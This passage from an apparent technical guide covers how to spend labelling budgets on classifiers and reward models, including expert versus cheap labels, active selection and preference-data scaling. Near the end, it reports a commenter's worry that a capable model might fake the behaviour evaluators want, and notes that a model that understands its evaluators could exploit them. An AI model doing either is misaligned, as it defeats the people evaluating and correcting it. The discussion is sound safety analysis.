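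Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine stratification and importance sampling to estimate a classifier's overall error rate. They divide the cases into groups and, within each group, favour those that a score, such as the classifier's own uncertainty, marks as more likely to be errors. On a private dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way estimated that rate about as precisely as 3,200 random ones. The gain depends on how well the score predicts errors. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling without groups did no better than random sampling, because the scores predicted errors poorly.

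### One label per case or three

Labelling errors matter most when the rate being measured is small. If 1% of the 3,000 cases labelled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect classifier will appear to raise 30 false alarms. A second annotator should therefore check every case labelled harmless that the classifier flags, and a random sample of the rest.

When the aim is to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers, it is usually better to label more test cases once each than to label fewer cases several times. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved that, for a large enough labelling budget, single labels give a higher chance of picking the better classifier than majority votes over fewer cases.

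With a fixed number of labels, a comparison of two classifiers is more reliable if each label goes to a different case than if each case gets three labels and a majority vote. If each label is correct with probability q, labelling errors shrink the measured difference between the classifiers to 2q − 1 times its true size. At q = 0.8 that factor is 0.6. A majority vote of three is correct 89.6% of the time, which raises the factor to 0.79, an improvement of 1.32 times. Using the same labels on three times as many cases instead reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or 1.73, while a vote of three can never improve the measured difference by more than 1.5 times. For example, with 600 labels and two classifiers that are right 80% and 85% of the time, with independent errors, a test using single labels identifies the better one about 91% of the time, compared with about 85% for votes of three.

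The theorem covers only large budgets and binary labels. Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets and found no exception. But they also list situations in which the advice fails, several of which are common in this field.

- The developer wants the error rate itself. With labels that are 80% correct, a classifier that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right only 74% of the time.
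- Unlabelled cases are expensive. A company that has found only 100 real attacks should label each of them several times.
- The labelling errors favour the worse classifier. This can happen if it learned from the same annotators and picked up their mistakes.

Dorner and Hardt also suggest collecting several labels for each example in a small first batch to find out whether the instructions are clear and the annotators are suitable.

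### Measuring the distance to a source

A developer who has a sample of deployment inputs can compare a data source with deployment before paying anyone to label it. One way is Ben-David and colleagues' method of training a classifier to tell the two apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) develops this into a statistical test. If the classifier beats chance on held-out inputs, the two distributions differ. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the test is poorly suited to small datasets, because the held-out inputs can't be used for training. With 100 held-out inputs, half from each distribution, the classifier has to get at least 59 right for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

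The classifier's probabilities also show which inputs are under-represented in the source. According to *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019), the odds that an input came from the target, multiplied by a known constant, equal the input's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. For example, suppose the classifier learned from 10,000 source messages and 1,000 target messages, and gives a message a 20% chance of being from the target. The odds are 0.25 and the constant is 10,000/1,000, so the message is 2.5 times as common in deployment as in the source. Developers can use this ratio, called the importance weight, to make under-represented examples count for more in training.

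Maximum mean discrepancy requires no training. It uses a measure of similarity between two texts, called a kernel, which developers usually compute from a language model's numerical representations of them. Its square is

(average similarity within the source) + (average similarity within the target) − 2 × (average similarity between source and target).

If those averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the result is 0.20. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. The value depends on the kernel, and there is no general way to convert it into an error rate.

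Both methods use only inputs, so they can overestimate or underestimate how much a difference in the data matters. If every forum message starts with a username, a classifier will separate forum messages from deployment messages perfectly, even though the usernames may not harm a model trained on the forum data. If the public and the pharmacists label the same questions by different standards, both methods will find no distance. Similarly, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro write that tests without labels can warn of drift after release but don't give an efficient estimate of the error rate.

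To compare error by subgroup, the developer trains on the source data and measures error on a labeled target test set separately for each language, length and type of request. The subgroups are often too small for firm conclusions. For example, with 50 Polish cases and a 20% error rate, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points. A developer who tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level should also expect about one false discovery.

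### Learning curves on target data

The most direct test is to plot the previous section's error curve for each data source and compare where the curves level off. In this invented example, the pharmacy company can buy comparisons from the public at $1 each or from pharmacy students at $10 each. The figures are the percentage of pharmacists' test comparisons that the reward model gets wrong.

| Training comparisons | Public | Students |
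|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| 500 | 35.9 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Extrapolated to unlimited data | 26 | 16 |

The first doubling of the public data reduces the error by 4.1 points and the second by 2.9, or about 0.7 times as much. Later doublings would presumably follow the same ratio, with reductions of 2.0 points, 1.4 and so on. These add up to about 7 points, so the curve flattens near 26%, while the students' curve flattens near 16%.

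The better purchase depends on the budget as well as the error floor, because the company pays per label. If the curves continue as they began, spending $5,000 would give an error of 29% with public comparisons and 34% with students' comparisons, while spending $50,000 would give 27% and 22%. The two sources would give the same error at about $12,000. A mixture may do better than either, and the company can test one in the same way.

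Real curves are noisier than these. With 1,000 test comparisons, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the last public figure had been 31.6 instead of 33.0, the curve would not appear to flatten. The company should therefore cover a wider range of sizes, repeat each training run on different subsets, and treat the floor as a rough estimate. It should also have two pharmacists label some of the same pairs. If they agree 85% of the time and err independently, each is right about 92% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would have a measured error of about 8%.

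Each important category needs its own curve because an average can hide large differences. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public preference sets. For one base model, the Tülu set gave 75% accuracy on factual errors and 76% on staying on topic, while the Skywork set gave 63% and 92%. Their averages over six categories were almost the same, at 69 and 71, and training on both sets raised the average to 73.

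### Why a good test score can make a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is only a stand-in for the quality of the policy it trains. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three responses just as well as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. But training raises a response's probability according to how far its score exceeds the average, and the best response exceeds it by 0.01 in the first set and by 0.4 in the second.

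Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the spread of scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. They proved that as this variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as (reward variance)^(−1/3). In a simplified setting, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong.

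To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy comparisons. They made a sixth by compressing the scores of the gold reward model, a separate model used in place of human judges, without changing its rankings. Four of the six are shown here, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
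|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 50% on-policy data | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 0% on-policy data | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked responses perfectly improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. The exact correlations mean little, because there were only six models and one was built to demonstrate this effect. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because with an inaccurate reward model true quality levels off sooner and may fall. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

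Malik and colleagues found a similar limit in their own benchmark, which asks a reward model to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling. They also used 17 reward models to train a policy that started at 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Nine models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all raised the policy's score to around 60, but the highest scorer, at 72.9, raised it only to 54.5. That reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu 3 model, which descends from the same base model but had different later training. Tülu-based reward models also did worse when their training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

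*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark scores. The policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to affect training, such as when a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but still scores it below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted results better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 across 13 reward models and four policies. A test built for the intended use may do better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models adapt to individual users, reports that its scores match policy quality much more closely than those of other benchmarks.

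A static test can therefore rule out bad reward models, but it's a weak guide to which of the good ones is best. To choose between those, the developer can train the policy briefly with each and have experts compare the resulting answers. With 400 comparisons, the developer could distinguish a true win rate of 57% from an even split about four times in five. At the pharmacists' price of $100 each, those comparisons would cost $40,000. With only 100 comparisons, which would cost $10,000, the true win rate would have to be about 64% to be detected as reliably.

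## Dividing a labelling budget between cheap and expert labels

The cases closest to deployment are often the hardest to label. A trial user's question about taking a herbal remedy with a blood thinner is the kind of case the pharmacy company's reward model will have to score, but a member of the public may well label it wrongly. The company therefore has to divide its budget between collecting relevant cases and getting them labelled correctly.

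In the earlier example, $100 bought both a pharmacist's judgement and a question from a trial user, but the company can buy the two separately. Members of the public can judge trial users' questions for $1 each, which gives relevant cases with some wrong labels. Pharmacists can judge simple questions from a public forum, which gives correct labels on less relevant cases. This second option is worth considering if simple questions take a pharmacist much less time, or if pharmacists often get the hard ones wrong.

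### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often the true answer is yes, and each label is correct with probability q regardless of the case being labelled. If the true rate is p, the observed rate is (2q − 1)p + (1 − q). A developer who knows q can recover p by subtracting 1 − q and dividing by 2q − 1, but the division multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(2q − 1)². When p is near 50%, each label is therefore worth (2q − 1)² of a perfect one, which is 0.36 for a label that is 80% reliable and about 0.10 for one that is 66% reliable. If expert labels are perfect and cheap labels cost a tenth as much, cheap labels are the better purchase when they are right more than about 66% of the time.

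This holds only for random errors. If the public consistently prefers the more reassuring answer about drug interactions, the limit on how much source data can help applies.

### Three budget regimes

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how the best split changes with the budget. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, on 8,000 correctly labelled examples of a yes-or-no task, then used it to label up to 50,500 more. They priced these weak labels at $0.10 each and correct labels at $1, in an imaginary currency. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. Averaged over five tasks, the best way to spend the budget was as follows.

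- Up to $64, weak labels alone gave the highest accuracy.
- From $256 to below $1,024, a mixture did best.
- From $1,024, correct labels alone did best.

Weak labels are right often enough to improve the model at first, but they stop helping once it has learned what it can from them. After that, a dollar spent on correct labels improves accuracy more. About a thousand correct labels are enough to train the model almost fully, so a developer who can afford that many doesn't need weak ones.

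Mallen and Belrose also compared several training methods on three of the tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy that each method reached within each budget.

| | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, then correct labels | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| The same, with two examples in the prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| The same as the first row, with correct labels bought where the model is unsure | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
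| Examples in the prompt, no training | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Best share of weak labels (first row) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

Most of these figures have a standard deviation of one to three points between runs. The 30% share of weak labels at $1,025 seems inconsistent with the threshold of $1,024, but the table covers fewer tasks, and weak labels are so cheap that this share takes only about 4% of the money. At $257, the best mixture would be roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, which splits the money about evenly.

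The pattern was similar when weak labels cost $0.50 or $0.01. When a better model produced the weak labels, mixing helped less, because weak labels alone worked well.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, 1,024 correctly labelled examples did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's full ability, while 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose never found a budget at which it benefited from weak labels. They call this weak evidence, because OpenAI's own training may have made these questions especially easy for the model. Today's models are far stronger than any of these, so they probably need fewer labels for tasks they can already partly do.

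The experiment varied label quality but kept relevance almost constant, since the weak and correct labels covered the same kinds of case and the test cases differed only slightly from the training cases. If the cheap labels had also come from a different population of questions, they would probably have stopped helping sooner, and expert labels would have been worth buying at a smaller budget. The best accuracy in the table is 88%, far below what an oversight classifier needs if it may flag only one harmless message in 1,000. Mallen and Belrose note that above 99% accuracy, correct labels might matter more, because they settle borderline cases, or less, because the model may already represent the task well.

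### Correct labels on easier cases

Another way to save money is to have people label cases that are easy enough to get right, and rely on the model to extend what it learns to harder ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on school science, university-level science and mathematics, trivia and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their main measure was

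supervision gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U),

where E, H and U are the accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, hard data and no data. If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right untrained, 60% after hard training data and 58% after easy training data, the easy data has recovered 80% of the gap.

The share recovered was usually between 70% and 100%. Prompts contained at most ten examples, and most of the other methods trained on at most 160. One of those methods trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, as an activation probe does. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, which would explain why so few are enough and why their difficulty matters so little.

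They also compared easy and hard data at equal cost. When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, easy data more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions. When hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, easy data gave better results once at least 10% of easy labels were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since even experts who have or are pursuing doctorates can get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. For university questions, training on 8th-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and training on 3rd-grade science recovered 57%.

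In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a reward model should generalise to hard problems better than the policy does. They trained reward models to judge each step of solutions to competition mathematics problems from difficulty levels 1 to 3 out of 5, then used them on all five levels.

Their best 7B policy solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model, which was trained on all five levels. But nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning came on the easy levels, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the hard levels it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of 262.

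The results were better when the reward model only had to choose between finished answers. In a test on programming problems, a 34B reward model trained on introductory exercises chose one of 16 programs for each problem. On interview-level problems, average accuracy rose from 14.5% for a single random program to 25.8%. On competition problems, it rose from 4.4% to 10.0%, slightly below the 11.3% that a policy trained on all levels reached without selection.

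Later tests are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured each question's difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on it. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β as σ(θ − β), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of one of the two responses. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was limited both from easy to hard questions and from hard to easy. It weakened as the gap in difficulty widened, and at large gaps the models sometimes did worse than they had before fine-tuning.

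Part of the disagreement may come from the training method. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except ordinary fine-tuning helped on the larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning helped most. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) nevertheless concludes that models trained mostly on easy examples struggle with harder ones, and that adding some difficult examples at key stages can help substantially.

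Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between what people find hard and what models find hard. Questions that are easy for people therefore probably include many that are hard for models, which could explain why Hase and colleagues saw such good transfer. A label's price and error rate depend on how hard the question is for people, but how well the training generalizes seems to depend on how hard it is for models. A developer can therefore look for cases that people label easily and the model gets wrong.

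None of these later experiments trained a reward model, so none directly tested Sun and colleagues' results. Even their hard problems had known answers. The pharmacy company could check this itself by training on questions that pharmacists find simple and measuring the error on a few dozen questions whose answers several pharmacists have agreed on together.

### Written feedback from experts

A preference label records one bit of an expert's judgement. The reward model may learn more from each case if the expert also explains the judgement. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using two tasks with no objectively right answer. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research, and Claude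 Opus 4.5 served as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each sample and scored it out of 100.

Training the policy directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 samples and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the full performance gap and tried to recover it with a reward model built from the same weaker model as the policy. They trained the policy against this reward model for a while, had the expert criticise a new batch of the policy's work, and used the critiques to update the reward model before resuming training.

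| How the expert's feedback was used | Stories: gap recovered | Research plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Not used to update the reward model | 8% | 39% |
| To write a scoring guide for the reward model's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| To fine-tune the reward model, smaller budget | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
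| To fine-tune the reward model, larger budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For stories, the scoring guides took about 3,000 expert samples in total. The smallest fine-tuning runs started with 3,000 expert samples and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000. For research plans, the scoring guides did no better than the weaker model with its original prompt.

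The expert's written feedback made a large difference. A reward model fine-tuned only on the expert's scores, with as many samples as the most expensive runs, began to mislead the policy within 200 training steps of every update. A reward model trained on the written feedback alone did as well as one trained on both the feedback and the scores.

Each scoring guide drew on only about ten critiques. Most of the expert samples in those runs went into choosing between guides and checking whether the policy was still improving, so a budget that covered only training labels would have run out early.

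The savings are measured in samples, so they may overstate the savings in money. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to choose between two answers and fifteen to both choose and explain, a tenfold reduction in samples cuts the cost by a factor of about 3.3. Ye and Benton used an AI model as the expert, and its judgements are probably more consistent than those of a group of people. They also ran each method only once or twice.

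### Buying labels where the model is unsure

Active selection uses the current model to help choose which cases to label next. The developer trains on the labels collected so far, scores unlabelled cases by how useful their labels would be, buys labels for the highest-scoring ones and trains again.

The simplest scoring rule is uncertainty sampling. If the model gives probability p to one of two labels, its uncertainty is the entropy

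−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, that means comparing two responses with nearly equal scores. A related quantity, p(1 − p), measures how much a comparison teaches about the weights of a simple reward model whose features are fixed. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a comparison with a predictable result teaches very little.

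In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, using uncertainty to choose which examples received correct labels helped little. It raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, which is within the variation between runs, and made no difference at the other budgets. The method also delays the correct labelling until the first stage of training has finished.

The rule scores each case separately, so it can select many cases that provide the same information. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) adapts a remedy called D-optimality from the statistics of experimental design. For each comparison, the method multiplies p(1 − p) by a matrix built from the difference between the two responses' internal representations. It then adds up these matrices over a batch and picks the batch whose total has the largest determinant. Suppose responses differ only in length and accuracy. Eight evenly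 matched comparisons that each differ by one unit of length give a matrix with 2 and 0 on its diagonal and a determinant of 0. If four of them differ by one unit of accuracy instead, the diagonal is 1 and 1 and the determinant is 1. The method therefore chooses the second batch, from which the developer can learn whether judges care about length or accuracy.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on public sets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three language models. D-optimality and a variant that takes earlier labels into account gave the best and most stable results. Both rules worked better when labels were collected 125 at a time, with retraining after each batch, than 1,000 at a time. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, especially with uncertainty sampling. But a gold reward model supplied the labels, and the reward models being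 trained were small networks on top of fixed text representations. People's labels are noisier, particularly when two responses are close in quality, and uncertainty sampling selects those comparisons.

Results since then conflict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used as little as one-sixth of the labelled data to match or beat fixed methods of choosing responses. Its two new rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, almost the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because such pairs give a good signal for fine-tuning a policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection had little or no benefit over random choice in online direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It tested one selection strategy on small models, and attributes the result to how much these models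 already know and how varied the policy's own responses are. Ye and Benton tried choosing samples on which the reward model's repeated scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, and neither method improved its agreement with the expert. But they chose only a handful of samples per prompt, so their result is weak evidence about buying thousands of labels.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a selection objective with a theoretical guarantee on how many labels it needs. Such a guarantee would be useful to a developer, but it depends on a model of how preferences arise, and the conflicting experiments suggest that the choice of model and candidate pool matters a lot.

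*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a summary of a Google Research post, describes replacing about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds on cases near the boundary between the classes. The resulting 3.25-billion-parameter model agreed with experts 55–65% better than before. Because Google changed both who labelled the cases and which cases they labelled, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from selecting cases near the boundary. Training on expert labels for 450 randomly chosen cases would have helped isolate that effect.

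Uncertainty sampling can also waste labels on outliers and on questions that experts disagree about. If 1% of 10,000 logged messages are garbled and the classifier assigns each a probability of about 50%, those 100 messages can use up a whole purchase of 100 labels. Questions on which pharmacists split evenly can also use up the budget, because the model stays unsure however many labels it gets. D-optimality doesn't necessarily help with outliers, since it favours large differences in representation and unusual texts often have them.

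Second, the rule misses confident errors because it relies on the model's own estimate of p, which is wrong in these cases. Suppose the pharmacy company's reward model has learned from the public that a reassuring answer is better, and gives a 2% chance that a judge will prefer the answer with a warning. Then p(1 − p) is about 0.02, less than a tenth of the maximum, so the rule puts the comparison near the bottom of the list. If a pharmacist labelled it and preferred the warning, the loss would be −ln 0.02 = 3.9, against 0.69 for an evenly matched pair.

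The company can limit both problems by labelling part of each batch at random and capping the number of labels for similar messages. If confident errors make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 300 messages has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Selection helps more when harmful examples are very rare, since most messages in a random sample are then harmless.

### How much data alignment will need

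Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* is a 2022 Alignment Forum post about whether aligning future systems will take a large or small amount of human data. If the amount is large, developers must delegate the work of producing it to many people, train them, and guard against mistakes and sabotage. One commenter gave the example of Google, which trains thousands of search raters to follow a 200-page handbook. If the amount is small, experts can examine every example closely, and developers could even consult the public about individual ones.

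The post lists several reasons to expect that little data will be enough. Larger pretrained models learn more from each example, and high-quality data may matter only in the last few rounds of training. Models might also do most of the reasoning about what is good for people, leaving human data only to identify the right objective. A model that already understands the instruction to do what its users intend needs very little further information to identify that instruction as its objective.

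There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A reward carries little information, and systems that learn simple video games from scratch can need tens of millions of attempts or more. Training that relies mostly on a model's own judgements may be unstable, and developers may not trust it without more human data. Teaching a model how its evaluators work could help it exploit them. As models take on more specialised work, people will have more to specify about how it should be done.

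One commenter hoped to keep human feedback below a few hundred hours in total so that alignment would stay cheap. The post's author replied that existing projects already used thousands of hours, and that developers would probably be willing to spend more than 1% of their training costs on alignment, which would pay for over a hundred times as much data if necessary.

Mallen and Belrose's results support the first side for tasks that a model already knows how to do, and Ye and Benton's results show that detailed feedback can replace many scores. But developers have so far moved toward larger datasets. The preference data for Tülu 3 covers several times as many prompts as the data for InstructGPT's reward model did. This doesn't show how much data is necessary, because cheap AI labels have made large datasets affordable whether or not developers need them.

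Other commenters objected to treating alignment as a question of data. Many policies can fit the same examples and behave differently elsewhere, so even perfect labels don't determine which one training will produce. The author agreed that good data doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations, but argued that every proposed method would still fail if its data were bad enough. Another commenter worried that a model that becomes highly capable before its alignment training might already have its own goals and could use its understanding of the evaluators to fake the behaviour they want. Rewarding good behaviour from the start might make it more likely to be genuine, but it would mean collecting labels while the model still learns slowly from each one.

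## Choosing comparisons for a reward model

Before training a policy, a developer has to decide which prompts to use, whose responses to compare and how many comparisons to collect. Experimental results differ on whether large public datasets or comparisons of the policy's own responses work better, partly because the experiments measure success differently.

### Early experiments with size and freshness

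In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on people's comparisons of summaries. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) report in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that each doubling of the data, up to about 65,000 comparisons, raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, eight times as much data adds only about 3.3 points.

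In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons contained only responses by Anthropic's early models. For the second, a third of the comparisons came from those early models, a third contained responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and the rest contained responses by recently trained policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. The newer responses were closer to what the next policy would write, but they were also better, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

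For Llama 2 (2023), Meta collected a large set of comparisons and kept updating it as the policy changed. It gathered more than a million comparisons and added public ones, for a total of about 2.9 million. Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons and a similar amount of other data. It trained the safety reward model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and the helpfulness data improved accuracy when both answers were safe. Accuracy was still improving with more data when Meta used the full dataset. Meta also kept collecting comparisons of its latest policy's responses, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the training data.

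Shen and colleagues trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. Training on more of a dataset usually raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from it, though larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. As few as 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's public set.

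### Tens of millions of comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million after checking the labels. People checked a small part under a strict protocol. Language models labelled more comparisons, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the human-checked comparisons and added data similar to the comparisons it got wrong. They then filtered the remaining millions automatically, using that reward model and another trained only on human-checked labels.

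An experiment on an early version of the dataset compared this process with simpler ones. The figures are average scores on public tests of reward models.

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons, unchecked | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, without human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected labels reversed and kept | 73.0 | 83.0 |

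Adding another 12 million unchecked comparisons left the reward model no better than at the start, while adding curated comparisons kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the first 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8% of the early version of the dataset, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The benefit of having people check the labels depended heavily on what information and tools they had. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points with notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 points with search engines, code execution and AI assistants.

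Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets, and one on all of them together. The combined set averaged 68.9 across seven tests, slightly below the best single dataset at 69.4. A set of 100,000 votes from Arena averaged only 61.7. But on the one test made up of votes from Arena's visitors, the Arena set scored 69.4, higher than any other public dataset and well above the combined set's 65.5. A developer whose product resembled Arena would have chosen badly by relying on the average. The curated 26 million comparisons later reached 77.3 on the same test, so enough well-checked data can also beat a small set from the right source.

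All these figures come from test sets. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the trained policy improves. They used several reward models to train two policies and averaged the results over four benchmarks of open-ended answers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| With the earlier 8B Skywork reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| With the new 8B Skywork reward model | 40.9 | 52.3 |

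The gains carry over to the policy, but the new reward model had more data and better-checked data, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra data. The prompts for policy training also came from Liu and colleagues' pool of comparisons, so the new reward model had probably trained on similar prompts, which Malik and colleagues found to be an advantage.

### Which judgements improve with scale

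More data seems to help with some judgements and not others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, into 15 million comparisons. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these comparisons and tracked the loss on three groups of tests.

- Some tests contained answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the point. The loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
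- Others had answers that could be checked, such as mathematics and code. The largest model improved on all six of these tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
- The rest recorded which answer people or GPT-4 preferred overall. More data didn't help at any model size.

Length explains part of the last result. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when forum users had preferred the longer answer, and 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Further training mostly raised the second figure, so the model came to rely less on length, which some of the preference tests reward. But when Wang and colleagues adjusted the tests for length and formatting, more data still didn't help, and they don't identify the reason. Forum users and the tests' judges may want different things, in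 which case collecting more votes can't fix the mismatch.

The choice of forum mattered more than the topic. Training on 800,000 comparisons from StackExchange gave 84.4% accuracy on RewardBench, while the same number from Reddit gave 77.0% and from Quora 69.0%. StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, although most of RewardBench is unrelated to mathematics. Training prompts can apparently be very different from the target prompts if the judgement is general, such as whether an answer is correct or addresses the question.

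Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three smaller public sets, with and without the forum training. The table gives accuracy without the forum training first, then with it.

| Comparisons for fine-tuning | Mathematics | Code | Arena visitors' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 60.8 → 69.3 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| 100,000 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
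| 800,000 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 72.2 → 73.5 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

Forum training helped in every case, especially when the fine-tuning set was small. But training on 15 million forum comparisons and then on 7,000 others gave lower accuracy in all three columns than training on 800,000 comparisons from ordinary preference data alone. The forum data were useful as a first stage of training but didn't replace data made for the purpose.

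This study also gives the cleaner evidence about policies. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on forum data first, then fine-tuned it and a second reward model on the same in-house comparisons, and trained a policy with each. On in-house tests, forum training raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 for code, from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 60.1 to 62.4 for mathematics. Creative writing improved even though more forum data hadn't helped on the preference tests, so flat results on those tests don't prove that extra data is useless. The gains on three public benchmarks were smaller, partly because two of the scores were already above 90.

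### Whose responses: evidence from direct preference optimisation

Most experiments that compare on-policy with off-policy pairs use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats

β × log(current probability of the response / its starting probability)

as the response's score and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to it. Training therefore makes the preferred response, called the chosen one, more probable relative to the rejected one.

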